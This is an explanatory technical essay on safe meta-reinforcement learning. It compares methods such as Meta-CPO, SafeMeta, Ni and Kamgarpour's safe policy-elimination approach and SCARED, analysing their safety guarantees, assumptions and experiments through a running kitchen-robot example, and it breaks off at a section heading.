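Here $\pi_t^*$ is the best feasible policy, $c_{\max}$ is the largest reward or cost of a single step, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The divergence in the first term measures how far the starting policy is from the best one, so a closer start gives a tighter bound. The meta-learner therefore searches for a starting policy that is close, on average, to the tasks' best policies. $D^2$, the smallest average divergence that any single starting policy can achieve, measures how similar the tasks are and is zero if one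 policy is best in all of them.

Suppose the meta-learner knows $D^2$ and sees each task's best policy once the task is over. Khattar and colleagues prove that after $T$ tasks the average excess is then at most

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J_{C,t}(\hat\pi_t) - d_t\big] \;\le\; \mathcal{O}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T} + D^2}\right)$$

where $\hat\pi_t$ is the policy that CRPO returns and $d_t$ is the budget. The average loss of reward has the same bound. Quadrupling the number of steps per task halves it. Going from 10 tasks to 1,000 shrinks it by a factor of 5.8 if $D^2 = 0$, but only by 1.8 if $D^2 = 0.1$, ignoring constants. A real agent never sees the best policies, so the researchers also prove a version that uses the policies it has learned, with an extra term for estimation error.

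The average on the left can satisfy the constraint even when one task is dangerous. Suppose the budget is one broken dish per meal in each of ten kitchens, and the robot breaks 0.5 dishes per meal in nine of them and 5 in the tenth. The average excess over the budget is (9 × −0.5 + 4) / 10 = −0.05, so the robot satisfies the constraint on average, although one family loses five times as many dishes as it agreed to. That family probably has an unusual kitchen, because the bound for a single task is loosest where the best policy is far from the shared start.

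The bound also covers only the policy that CRPO returns at the end of each task, so it doesn't limit how many dishes the robot breaks while learning that policy. The proof requires the starting policy to give every action some minimum probability in every state, since the divergence could otherwise be infinite. A robot's first policy in a new kitchen therefore has some chance of taking each harmful action available to it.

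*All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) also deals with tasks that arrive in sequence, but aims for safety throughout. It treats choosing the meta-parameters for the next task as a separate reinforcement learning problem in which the tasks are the states.

### Constraints at both levels

Cho and Sun (2023), in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, put a cost limit into each update. Their method, Meta-CPO, uses an algorithm called constrained policy optimization (CPO) both to adapt to a task and to improve the starting weights. To adapt, the agent chooses the change in weights $\Delta$ that solves

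$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta, \qquad b + a^\top \Delta \le 0$$

The vectors $g$ and $a$ are the gradients of reward and cost, and $b$ is the current policy's cost minus the budget. Linear estimates based on these gradients are accurate only for small changes to the policy, so the first condition limits the distance between the new and old policies, measured using the matrix $H$. If no change meets both conditions, the agent ignores the reward and lowers the cost as much as the first condition allows.

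Meta-training requires computing how the adapted weights depend on the starting weights. In MAML the adapted weights come from a gradient step, but here they are the solution to an optimization problem. Because the problem is convex, a known set of equations determines its solution. Cho and Sun differentiate these equations to find how the solution changes with the starting weights.

Each adaptation step therefore enforces the current task's budget, as far as the estimates are accurate. But if the starting policy exceeds the budget, the robot may need several updates to get back within it, and it keeps breaking dishes in the meantime. This can happen in a particular kitchen because the constraint on the starting weights limits only the average cost over the training tasks. Ni and Kamgarpour describe Meta-CPO as guaranteeing safety after adaptation but not during it.

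*Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Daaboul, Kuhm and colleagues, 2024) also includes each task's constraints in meta-training, so that adaptation begins from safer weights. Its method, C-MAML, leaves out second derivatives to save computation and uses one safety critic for all tasks when it updates the starting weights.

### SafeMeta: an update with an explicit solution

In *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Zhu (2025) set the stricter goal that every policy the agent uses while adapting should be feasible. Later papers, including *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, call Xu and Zhu's method SafeMeta.

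SafeMeta's update uses advantages. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the extra return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy, compared with following that policy from the start. The cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$ is the same comparison for cost. With a single constraint, one update turns the starting policy $\pi_\phi$ into

$$\pi'(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_\phi(a|s)\,\exp\left(\frac{A(s,a) - u\,A_C(s,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

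The update makes an action more likely if it has a high reward advantage and a low cost advantage, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger $\eta$ makes the change smaller. Finding the new policy only requires solving for the Lagrange multiplier $u$, which has one number per constraint, so it takes little computation.

The robot from the earlier example can rush (10 points and four broken dishes per meal) or take care (6 points and none), with a budget of one broken dish per meal. Its starting policy rushes through 10% of meals, and $\eta = 2$. If the update ignored broken dishes ($u=0$), the robot would rush through 45% of meals and break 1.8 dishes per meal. With $u = 0.45$, it rushes through 25% and breaks exactly one dish per meal. In a kitchen with unbreakable dishes, $u$ stays at zero, and the share of rushed meals rises to 45% after one update and 86% after two.

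### When every updated policy is feasible

The robot in this example makes one choice per meal, so it can calculate exactly how many dishes a new policy will break. In a longer task, a change of policy also changes which states the agent reaches, and advantages measured under the old policy then predict the new cost only approximately. SafeMeta allows for this by adding a margin to the predicted cost, which grows with the distance between the two policies. In the theorem, the weight on this distance is

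$$\lambda_C = \frac{2\gamma\,\alpha\,A_C^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $A_C^{\max}$ is a limit on the size of the cost advantages and $\alpha$ is a constant. The margin has to cover the worst case, so it can be very large. The factor $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 180 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 19,800 for 0.99. An agent that used the full margin might be able to change its policy only slightly at each update.

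Xu and Zhu prove that if the current policy is feasible and the margins are large enough, the update has a solution, and the new policy is feasible and earns at least as much reward as the old one. The new policy then meets the conditions for the next update, so if the first policy is feasible, every later one is too. They call this property anytime safety.

This guarantee still concerns only expected cost, and Li and colleagues object that such a standard lets the agent enter unsafe states.

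### A starting policy that is safe in every task

Meta-training has to supply the feasible start. SafeMeta looks for the parameters $\phi$ that solve

$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[J_\tau(\pi'_\tau)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C,\tau}(\pi_\phi) \le d_\tau + \delta_C \;\text{ for every task } \tau$$

The objective scores the policy $\pi'_\tau$ that results from one update in task $\tau$. The constraint applies to the starting policy in each task separately, so safety in one task can't make up for danger in another. Ni and Kamgarpour explain that training handles the many constraints by working, at each iteration, on the task in which the current policy has the largest violation.

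This approach assumes that a single policy can satisfy the safety constraints in every task with some margin. In the earlier example, cooking on the hotplate would be such a policy. But suppose the left knob turns off the burner in half of all kitchens and turns it up in the other half. A starting policy that can't tell the kitchens apart may have to leave the stove off. The more the kitchens differ in what is dangerous, the more cautious the shared starting policy has to be.

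The number $\delta_C$ sets how much leeway the starting policy has. Xu and Zhu's main theorem describes a trade-off that depends on

$$B = \frac{4\gamma\,\alpha\,A_C^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,R$$

where $R$ measures how much the tasks differ. With $\delta_C = 0$, the adapted policy stays within the budget in every task. The theorem then compares its reward with that of the best policy whose cost is at least $B$ below the budget. With $\delta_C = B$, the comparison is with the best feasible policy, but the adapted policy may exceed the budget by up to $B$. In both cases, the average reward falls short of the comparison by at most an amount that grows with the variation among tasks.

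If $B$ were 0.3 dishes in the rushing example, the strict setting would compare the robot with one that breaks 0.7 dishes per meal and earns 6.7 points. The looser setting would compare it with one that earns 7 points, but the robot itself might break 1.3 dishes. Because $B$ also has $(1-\gamma)^2$ in its denominator, it can exceed the whole budget in long tasks. No policy can have a cost that far below the budget, so the strict version of the theorem would then give no guarantee about reward.

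### Avoiding second derivatives

MAML's meta-training differentiates through a gradient step, and the resulting second derivatives take a lot of computation. SafeMeta's formula gives the adapted policy directly in terms of the starting policy, the advantages and $u$. Xu and Zhu use this formula to train the starting policy without second derivatives. They also avoid differentiating through the solution of a convex problem, which Meta-CPO does.

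However, the formula treats the advantages as known. The objective therefore favours an initial policy from which one accurate update leads to a good policy, but doesn't reward collecting the data that would make the update accurate. SafeMeta explores only through the randomness of its current policy, and doesn't learn to investigate a kitchen as RL² or DREAM might.

This creates a conflict between a safe start and fast adaptation. The update multiplies existing probabilities, so an action that starts with almost no probability stays rare for many updates, even where it would be harmless. A robot that almost never rushes at first also gets almost no data about how many dishes rushing breaks. Khattar and colleagues' minimum probability avoids this problem but introduces some risk from the first step.

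### Xu and Zhu's experiments

Xu and Zhu tested SafeMeta in six simulated environments. In three of them, a HalfCheetah, a one-legged Hopper or a Humanoid had to move under a cost limit. The other three, Car-Circle, Point-Circle and Point-Button, tested collision avoidance. The baselines were Meta-CPO, MAML with a cost penalty, and Meta-CRPO, which uses the same single-task algorithm as Khattar and colleagues' method.

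Xu and Zhu measured the average reward and the highest cost in any test task over about 15 updates. A claim about every task requires the highest cost, because the average can stay within the limit even when one task exceeds it, as with the tenth kitchen above. They report that SafeMeta earned more reward than existing methods while complying strictly with the cost limits. It was also up to 70% faster in training and 50% faster in testing. These speedups are in computing time, so they don't show whether SafeMeta needs fewer episodes, which matters more when each episode can do damage.

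### Results from researchers with competing methods

Three later papers assess SafeMeta less favourably. Each introduces a rival method, so its authors had more reason to get good results from their own algorithm than from SafeMeta.

Li and colleagues left three gradient-based methods (SafeMeta, Meta-CPO and Khattar and colleagues' method) out of their ISDAC tests because of poor performance. They suggest that the three may need too much data, which is plausible because these methods need fresh episodes from the current policy for their updates, while ISDAC can reuse old ones. But Li and colleagues give no scores for these attempts, so poor tuning could also explain the results.

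*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* introduces SCARED, an agent that adapts with fixed weights, and compares it with SafeMeta, running SafeMeta from Xu and Zhu's original code. SafeMeta trained for 15,000 iterations with 20 tasks in each. In tasks where a simulated HalfCheetah or Ant had to run at different target speeds, SafeMeta earned higher returns than MAML with a penalty, but its violations did not decrease as it adapted. Its behaviour also stayed the same when the researchers changed the cost budget.

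In the paper's other tasks, the agent had to find a goal among obstacles it couldn't see. The goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre of the map in training and near the edges in testing. A starting policy that avoids obstacles in the centre may run straight into those at the edges, so SafeMeta's guarantee doesn't apply to this test. The speed tasks are a fairer test, because the new target speeds came from the same range as those in training. If the theorem's conditions had held there, SafeMeta's expected cost would have been within the budget from the first episode. The starting policy may have been infeasible, the margins too small or the advantage estimates wrong. The paper instead attributes the result to SafeMeta's lack of memory across episodes, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

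Ni and Kamgarpour criticize the proof for assuming that the agent knows the test task. In their gridworld test, SafeMeta stayed safe but gave up more reward while learning than their method did. An agent that doesn't know the task has to estimate the advantages from a limited number of episodes, and a mistake can make the policy infeasible at the first update. Suppose the robot that rushes through 10% of meals has rushed only once so far and broke two dishes instead of the usual four. It predicts that rushing through 45% of meals would break 0.9 dishes per meal, which is within the budget, so it leaves $u$ at zero and makes the change. It then breaks 1.8 dishes per meal until it collects enough new data to correct the estimate.

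## A proof of safe adaptation on an unknown task

SafeMeta's guarantee assumes that the agent knows the task it is adapting to. Ni and Kamgarpour drop this assumption in a method published in January 2026 and presented that year at ICML, a machine learning conference. Their agent adapts to the new task by choosing among policies computed in simulation, rather than by adjusting a network's weights. It uses an untested policy in only a small share of its episodes until the results justify a larger share. They prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses while adapting is feasible.

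### Trying candidates and discarding them

The method extends policy collection-elimination, an algorithm for tasks without costs from *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022). In simulation, the algorithm samples many tasks and computes a near-optimal policy for each. It keeps a small set of these policies, chosen so that for almost every sampled task, at least one policy in the set performs nearly as well as the best policy for that task. It stores each policy with the return the agent should expect from it.

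In a new task, the agent runs the policy with the highest predicted return. If the average return differs from the prediction by more than chance would explain, the agent discards that policy and tries the next. Suppose a robot has three candidate policies for a new kitchen, with predicted returns of 10, 8 and 6 points per meal. It tries the first, averages 5 points and discards it. If the second averages 8 points, the robot keeps it. The robot may still not know which kitchen it is in, but the only remaining candidate has a lower predicted return, so it has no reason to switch.

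Ye and colleagues measure success by regret, the total reward the agent loses over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy for the task. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with every episode, their bound on regret is $\sqrt{CK}$, where $C$ is the smallest number of tasks that together account for nearly all the probability in the distribution. Standard bounds for learning without pre-training grow with the number of states and actions, but neither number appears in this bound.

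This procedure is unsafe when trying the wrong policy can cause harm. The 10-point policy may come from a kitchen full of steel bowls, and in a kitchen full of wine glasses the robot would break some before learning that the policy doesn't suit the task.

### What the agent brings from simulation

Ni and Kamgarpour's training phase collects representative tasks instead of policies. Two tasks count as neighbours if their rewards, costs, starting states and transition probabilities all differ by at most a small number $\varepsilon$. The algorithm draws a large sample of tasks, repeatedly picks the one with the most neighbours not yet covered, and stops when nearly all the sampled tasks have a representative nearby. If the sample is too small to show that the representatives also cover the rest of the distribution, the algorithm doubles the sample size and starts again.

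It then computes a near-optimal policy for each representative task, and one cautious policy $\pi_s$ for all of them. A policy's margin is the budget minus its expected cost. A feasible policy has a margin of at least zero, but the cautious policy must have a margin of at least $\xi > 0$ in every representative task. For each of these tasks, the agent stores the expected reward and margin of the task's own policy and of the cautious policy.

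### Raising the candidate's share

In the new task, the agent picks the candidate $\pi_l$ with the highest predicted reward, as in Ye and colleagues' method, but runs the mixture

$$\pi_{l,m} = (1-\alpha_{l,m})\,\pi_s + \alpha_{l,m}\,\pi_l$$

In each episode, the agent runs the candidate with probability $\alpha_{l,m}$ and the cautious policy otherwise, where $m$ is the number of times the agent has raised this candidate's probability.

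The share starts at zero, so at first the agent runs only the cautious policy. It can already learn from this, because the stored values include the cautious policy's expected results in the candidate's task. If the actual results differ too much from those, the agent discards the candidate without running it.

If the results agree, the agent raises the share to a level that would be safe even if the candidate were as bad as possible. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the cautious policy's predicted margin is 1, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough to ignore. Each step can change the margin by at most 1 in Ni and Kamgarpour's formulation, so no policy can have a margin below −10. The agent runs the cautious policy until the data show that its true margin is at least half the predicted one, or 0.5. The mixture is then certain to be feasible if

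$$(1-\alpha)\times 0.5 - \alpha \times 10 \ge 0$$

which gives a first share of 1/21, or about 5%.

The agent now runs this mixture and again compares its average reward and cost with the predictions. If they match closely enough, the candidate can't be as bad as the worst case, so a larger share is safe. The later shares follow

$$\alpha_{l,m+1} = \frac{\alpha_{l,1}}{\alpha_{l,1} + (1-\alpha_{l,1})\,C_l^{\,m}}, \qquad C_l = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{(4L+9)\,\varepsilon}{3\,v_{l,s}}$$

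Here $v_{l,s}$ is the cautious policy's predicted margin, and the formula on the left omits further terms in $\varepsilon$. The constant $L$ limits how much a policy's value can differ between neighbouring tasks. When $\varepsilon$ is negligible, $C_l$ is 2/3, and each increase multiplies the odds of running the candidate by 1.5. The candidate's share then rises from 1/21 to 28% after five further increases, 74% after ten and 96% after fifteen.

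The main text of the paper prints $C_l$ without the $\varepsilon$, which must be a misprint. With a discount factor of 0.9, $L$ is 190, so the printed factor would be about 257 in this example and the candidate's share would shrink at every step. The appendix includes the $\varepsilon$, and its version agrees with the step-by-step calculation in the safety proof. (The appendix's own formula for the share has an exponent that is one too high, which the main text gets right.)

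The agent needs a great deal of data for each increase. The number of episodes is at least

$$\frac{32\,\ln(4K/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2\,v_{l,m}^2}$$

where $v_{l,m}$ is the mixture's predicted margin and $\delta$ sets the chance of error. For $\delta = 0.001$ and 10 million planned episodes, the robot in the example has to run the cautious policy about 78,000 times before it tries the candidate at all. If the candidate's predicted cost is exactly on budget, the margin shrinks as its share grows, and reaching 74% takes about 2.3 million episodes. A proof has to allow for the worst case, so a practical version might use far fewer, but the theorem would no longer cover it.

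### The theorem

Suppose some policy has a margin of at least $\xi$ in every possible task, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough that $(8L+18)\,\varepsilon \le \xi$. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that for a test task drawn from the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$, with probability at least $1 - 26\delta - 9\delta \ln C_\varepsilon(\mathcal{D},\delta)$, every policy the agent runs is feasible and its regret over $K$ episodes is at most

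$$\tilde{\mathcal{O}}\left(\frac{\sqrt{C_\varepsilon(\mathcal{D},\delta)\,K}}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\xi} + \frac{\varepsilon K}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\xi}\right)$$

The tilde means the bound omits logarithmic factors. $C_\varepsilon(\mathcal{D},\delta)$ is the covering number of the task distribution, the smallest number of tasks whose $\varepsilon$-neighbourhoods contain at least $1-\delta$ of the probability. The first term grows more slowly than $K$, so its contribution per episode shrinks towards zero, but the second term's does not, because the candidates come from tasks that only approximately match the real one.

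The proof of safety works by induction. The cautious policy is feasible, and whenever the current mixture is feasible and has passed its check, the next mixture is feasible too. The proof also shows that the agent is unlikely to discard the candidate that fits the real task, because that candidate's predictions are nearly right.

Ni and Kamgarpour also analyse a version that runs each candidate directly, without mixing. Its total excess cost is bounded, but individual policies can exceed the budget. The first term of its regret bound is smaller than the mixed version's by a factor of $1/((1-\gamma)\xi)$, which is 10 in the example, so by this measure safe exploration makes learning noticeably less efficient.

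### How much data any method would need

To end with a feasible policy whose reward is within about $\varepsilon$ of the best, the algorithm needs

$$\tilde{\mathcal{O}}\left(\frac{N}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\xi^2\,\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

samples from the test task. In this expression $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss of reward, and $N$ is the covering number for neighbourhoods of size $\xi\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3$. The representatives therefore have to match real tasks much more closely, to within 0.0001 for a permitted loss of 0.1 in the example.

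Ni and Kamgarpour prove a lower bound of the same form, so on some task distributions no algorithm can improve on the result by more than logarithmic factors. They adapt a construction from *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022), in which a small error in estimating cost can make the best policy look infeasible and lead to a large loss of reward. A smaller margin requires a more precise estimate, which is why $\xi^2$ appears in the denominator. In their version, the agent has to tell apart tasks that differ in single transition probabilities.

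The lower bound applies even to an algorithm that can try any action in any state of the test task and may exceed the budget while learning, as long as its final policy is feasible. So in these hard cases, the extra data is needed because the final policy must stay within the budget, and keeping every intermediate policy feasible doesn't increase the order of the data requirement.

### When training helps little

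Training is worthwhile when a few representatives cover most of the distribution. If the tasks vary in one quantity that follows a bell curve, the covering number is proportional to the width of the curve and to $1/\varepsilon$. Halving the permitted loss of reward then doubles the number of representatives and multiplies the number of samples needed by 8. If five independent quantities vary uniformly, halving the loss takes about 128 times as many samples, and real kitchens differ in far more than five ways.

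The alternative is to learn the new task from scratch. DOPE+, which also keeps every policy feasible, learns a model of the task and needs a number of samples proportional to $|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. That product is 9,604 for a grid of 49 cells and four actions. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives a better rate for an agent without pre-training that must end with a feasible policy. The rate has almost the same form as Ni and Kamgarpour's, but with $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$, or 196 on this grid, in place of the covering number. The paper derives it by bounding total violation during learning, which is a weaker requirement than keeping every policy feasible. If safety during learning doesn't matter, pre-training on a distribution that needs thousands of representatives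 may therefore offer no advantage on a grid this small.

The benefit of training can also shrink over a long trial. Ye and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which knowing the exact task distribution eventually reduces an agent's regret by at most a factor of 16, compared with knowing nothing about it. The knowledge from training stays fixed while the agent keeps collecting data from the task itself. The agent can still benefit greatly in its first episodes, which matter most when early mistakes do serious harm.

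### The gridworld experiment

Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid. The agent earns 10 points per step once it reaches the goal, and entering an unsafe cell in the third or fifth column incurs a cost of 10. The discount factor is 0.9, and the limit on expected discounted cost is 1.5. Tasks differ only in how often noise replaces the agent's chosen move with a random one. The noise level follows a bell curve centred on 0.3 and cut off at 0 and 0.5. The best route is a shortcut up the fourth column, between the unsafe cells, when there is little noise, and the longer way round the edge when there is more.

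The researchers compared their method with SafeMeta, DOPE+ and LB-SGD. LB-SGD is an existing optimization method that they had applied to CMDPs in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023). It adds the logarithm of the margin to the objective. This logarithm falls without limit as the margin approaches zero, so the updates tend to stay inside the safe region. All four methods started from the same cautious policy. In 10 runs, each on a newly drawn task, all four kept their expected cost within the budget, and the researchers' method had about 50% less regret than the best of the others.

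This supports the theory in a setting that suits it very well. A single number describes each task, so the researchers could find neighbours by comparing noise levels. They could compute the best policies exactly because the simulated grid is small and fully known. Finding a cautious policy was also easy. A policy that is feasible at the highest noise level is feasible at every lower one, so they used the best policy for a noise level of 0.5. It would be harder to choose a cautious policy this way for kitchens, because nobody knows which kitchen is the most dangerous in every respect.

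The budget also allows an agent to enter unsafe cells fairly often. Entering one once, after five steps, has a discounted cost of about 5.9. An agent that did this in a quarter of its episodes and otherwise avoided unsafe cells would still be within the budget.

### What the proof assumes

The method needs a starting policy that is safe in every task by a positive margin, as does Xu and Zhu's. Ni and Kamgarpour give the example of a driving policy that avoids collisions everywhere. Standing still may also qualify, though not for a drone in flight or a robot whose pan is already burning. A small margin slows the method. Reducing it from 1 to 0.1 lowers the first share from about 5% to 0.5% and raises the required samples at least a hundredfold. In *SPiDR* (2025), policies trained entirely in simulation satisfied their constraints on two real robots without further learning, which is some evidence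 that such policies exist outside toy problems.

The test task must also come from the training distribution, and the simulator must be very accurate. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 1, the theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most about 0.00065, so each transition probability in the real task has to match a representative's to within 0.065 percentage points. Even at that accuracy, the candidate's share would level off at 50%. If the real kitchen resembles none of the simulated ones, the cautious policy itself may be unsafe, and the agent would discover this only by running it. Ni and Kamgarpour leave such distribution shifts to future work.

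The theorem's guarantee also needs a very small $\delta$ to hold with high probability. With $\delta = 0.001$ and a covering number of 100, it holds with about 93% probability, and training begins with a sample of at least 48 million simulated tasks, in which the agent may violate constraints freely. The remaining 7% includes rare tasks that no representative covers, so a family with a very unusual kitchen has the least protection.

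Even when the guarantee holds, it limits expected cost, not actual harm. This is weaker than what Ni and Kamgarpour describe elsewhere. They call safe exploration "no constraint violation" in their conference slides and write of ensuring that safety is "never violated" in the paper's lay summary. Suppose the candidate in the example has a predicted margin of zero but a true margin of −10, the worst possible. If the candidate's share of the mixture is 1/21, the mixture's true margin is still about 0.48, so the mixture is feasible. With the same $\delta$ and number of planned episodes as before, the agent needs roughly 21,500 episodes to notice the difference from the cost alone. By then it has run the harmful candidate about 1,000 times.

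### A rule for exploring, written by people

The agent explores the new task using a rule, written by Ni and Kamgarpour, that determines which candidate to try, how often to run it and when to give up on it. Training supplies the policies and predictions but doesn't teach the agent how to explore. This makes the proof possible, because the proof only has to cover mixtures of two policies in known proportions, not any exploration a trained network might produce.

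The rule can also be slow to identify a task that a learned explorer would identify at once. In the eleven-armed bandit, RL² learned to pull the arm that revealed the target. Ni and Kamgarpour's method would compute the best policy for each known target, which is to pull the target arm, and then try these policies one after another. None of them pulls the informative arm, because an agent that already knows the target doesn't need the information.

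*Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that regret must grow in proportion to the number of tasks if we assume only that the tasks differ by some minimum amount. Stronger assumptions about how easily the agent can tell tasks apart allow faster learning, and Ni and Kamgarpour suggest using such structure to improve their method. Their proof covers only policies that choose actions based on the current state alone, so it doesn't apply to an agent like RL², whose actions depend on everything it has seen in the trial.

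## Safety budgets for agents whose weights stay fixed: SCARED and its successors

Amir Moeini, Minjae Kwon and colleagues at the University of Virginia have written three linked papers about safety budgets for agents that, like RL², adapt without changing their weights. SCARED, from September 2025, trains the agent with a penalty for exceeding the budget. A shield from May 2026 checks each action against the remaining budget. A paper from November 2026 returns to the older method of training the agent by imitation, and measures how often agents exceed the budget and by how much. All the experiments were run in simulation, and no theorem in the three papers guarantees that an agent will stay within its budget on a new task.

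### A limit on every episode

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, which the researchers presented at ICML 2026, describes SCARED. The method trains a transformer by reinforcement learning on many tasks. At each step the network receives a record of the trial so far, including the cost of every past action, and this record carries over from one episode to the next. For a trial of $K$ episodes, in which episode $\tau_k$ has return $G(\tau_k)$ and total cost $G_c(\tau_k)$, the goal is

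$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(\tau_k)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[G_c(\tau_k)\big] \le \delta \;\text{ for every } k$$

The limit $\delta$ applies to each episode separately, so careful dinners late in the trial can't make up for a reckless first one.

The limit still concerns only expected cost, and it doesn't cap the total over the trial.

### One price for all the episodes

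SCARED uses one Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for all episodes. The textbook approach would give each episode its own, but designers would then have to fix the number of episodes before training, and if some training trials were shorter, the multipliers for later episodes would get fewer updates. SCARED also uses a single multiplier because separate ones made training less stable in the researchers' grid experiments.

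An ordinary multiplier, however, also charges for cost in episodes that are well within the budget. SCARED charges only for the excess. The policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(\tau_k)\right] - \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[\mathbb{E}\big[G_c(\tau_k)\big] - \delta\Big]_+$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

The difference matters for the robot that can rush (10 points and four broken dishes per meal) or take care (6 points and none), with a budget of one broken dish per meal. With an ordinary multiplier above 1 point per dish, it never rushes. If the penalty covers only breakages beyond the budget, any multiplier above 1 leads to the best policy within the budget, which is to rush through a quarter of its meals. Training therefore doesn't have to find one exact multiplier.

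The price itself depends on the worst episode of the trial:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \Big[\lambda + \eta\, \max_k \big(\mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)] - \delta\big)\Big]_+$$

It keeps rising as long as even one episode is over budget, however safe the others are.

### What the fixed-point theorem covers

Training alternates between improving the policy under the current cost penalty and adjusting that penalty. At a fixed point, the policy is optimal for the current penalty, and the penalty no longer changes. The researchers prove that if training reaches a fixed point, the policy keeps each episode's expected cost within the budget and earns as much as any policy that does so. They also prove that every policy that is optimal within the budget belongs to some fixed point. The proof assumes that an optimal feasible policy exists, that returns and costs change continuously with the policy, and that the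 problem has a zero duality gap.

The theorem doesn't show that training reaches a fixed point, and the researchers say that a full convergence proof is beyond the scope of their work. Training can also enforce the limit only on the training tasks, and the proof doesn't relate the robot's costs on those tasks to its costs in a new kitchen.

The theorem also applies the budget to an episode's expected cost, while the practical algorithm penalizes each recorded episode whose actual cost exceeded the budget. This probably makes the algorithm more cautious. A robot that rushes through one meal in four, breaking four dishes each time, breaks one dish per meal on average. This robot is optimal under the theorem, but the algorithm would penalize it for every rushed meal.

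### The remaining budget as an input

A SCARED agent also receives its remaining budget as an input at every step, so a robot that may break three dishes can act differently once it has broken two. During training, the researchers draw a random budget for each trial, so the network trains on many limits. A user can then set the budget for a new task without retraining the agent. SafeMeta did not allow this in the researchers' tests.

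### Obstacles the agent can find only by hitting them

The main test takes place on a 9-by-9 grid with one goal and 25 obstacles. The agent sees only its own position. It gets 1 point for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and incurs a cost of 1 each time it steps on an obstacle. A trial has 50 episodes of at most 30 steps. Two further tests use continuous space, where a simulated point robot or car has to find the goal without sensors for the goal or the obstacles.

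In training, the probability of an obstacle in a given cell is proportional to $e^{-\alpha d}$, where $d$ is the distance from the centre, where the agent starts. In testing it is proportional to $e^{\alpha d}$, and goals shift outwards in the same way. The experiments use $\alpha = 0.5$, which makes a cell beside the centre about 10 times as likely as a corner cell to get any particular obstacle in training, and about a tenth as likely in testing. The researchers prove that the two distributions separate completely as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, but at 0.5 the distributions for a single obstacle still overlap by about half. The test is harder than the usual one, which only moves the goal to an unused spot among the old ones, but its layouts are not completely unlike those in training.

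The remaining tasks use the HalfCheetah and Ant robots, which incur a cost when they run faster than a hidden limit. The limits in testing are new but come from the same range as in training.

In all five environments, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell as the record grew. Larger budgets led to higher returns. The highest episode cost in each trial followed the requested budget closely, and nearly all episodes stayed within it. These maxima were averaged over many test tasks, so individual trials may have exceeded the budget by more. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* states in its abstract that the agent "keeps the accumulated cost within a user-specified safety budget", which is a stronger claim than an average can support.

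The agent learns where an obstacle is by stepping on it, so in these tasks it uses the budget to explore. That is reasonable when each collision does a little damage, but not when the first would destroy the robot. Even the smallest budget in the grid tests, 1, allowed one collision per episode. The researchers add that designers must be able to measure the relevant harm, and that the method doesn't remove the risk from hazards nobody has modelled.

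### A shield that compares each action with what is left

A SCARED agent receives its remaining budget as an input, but nothing forces it to stay within that budget. It may still give a high probability to an action that is likely to exceed it. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* adds an explicit check. The paper's formal objective is looser than SCARED's because it limits only the average cost over all episodes of a trial, so a low-cost episode can offset a high-cost one.

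The shield relies on four cost critics, networks that estimate how much cost will follow an action in the rest of the episode. They work from a summary $z_t$ of the current state and the record, so their estimates can change as the agent learns about its task. The shield uses the highest of the four estimates, $\hat Q_C^+$, to reduce the chance of underestimating the danger. The barrier value of an action is the remaining budget $B_t$ minus this estimate:

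$$b(z_t, B_t, a) = B_t - \hat Q_C^+(z_t, a)$$

A negative value means that the action will probably cost more than the agent can afford. The shield then lowers the action's probability:

$$\pi_{\text{soft}}(a) \;\propto\; \pi(a)\, \exp\big(-[-b(z_t, B_t, a)]_+\big)$$

Suppose the robot may break one more dish. It is considering three actions, which are predicted to break 0.5, 1 and 3 dishes and have probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. The first two fit the budget, so their probabilities don't change before rescaling. The third exceeds it by 2, so its probability falls to $0.5\,e^{-2}$, or about 0.07. After rescaling, the probabilities are 35%, 53% and 12%. The risky action has become much less likely, but the robot can still choose it, whereas ISDAC's filter replaces a rejected action. The researchers also tested a hard version, which removes actions that exceed the budget whenever another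 action fits it. It gave similar results in most environments, and they kept the soft version because a small error in an estimate can't turn an allowed action into a forbidden one.

When a robot has infinitely many possible movements, the shield can't check them all. It draws eight from the policy and chooses among those.

The shield used in the experiments is more lenient than the formula. It multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 on the grid and in the running tasks, and by 1.5 in the point and car tasks. With 10 units of budget left, it therefore penalizes an action only when the predicted cost exceeds 12.5 or 15, depending on the task.

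### How errors use up the margin

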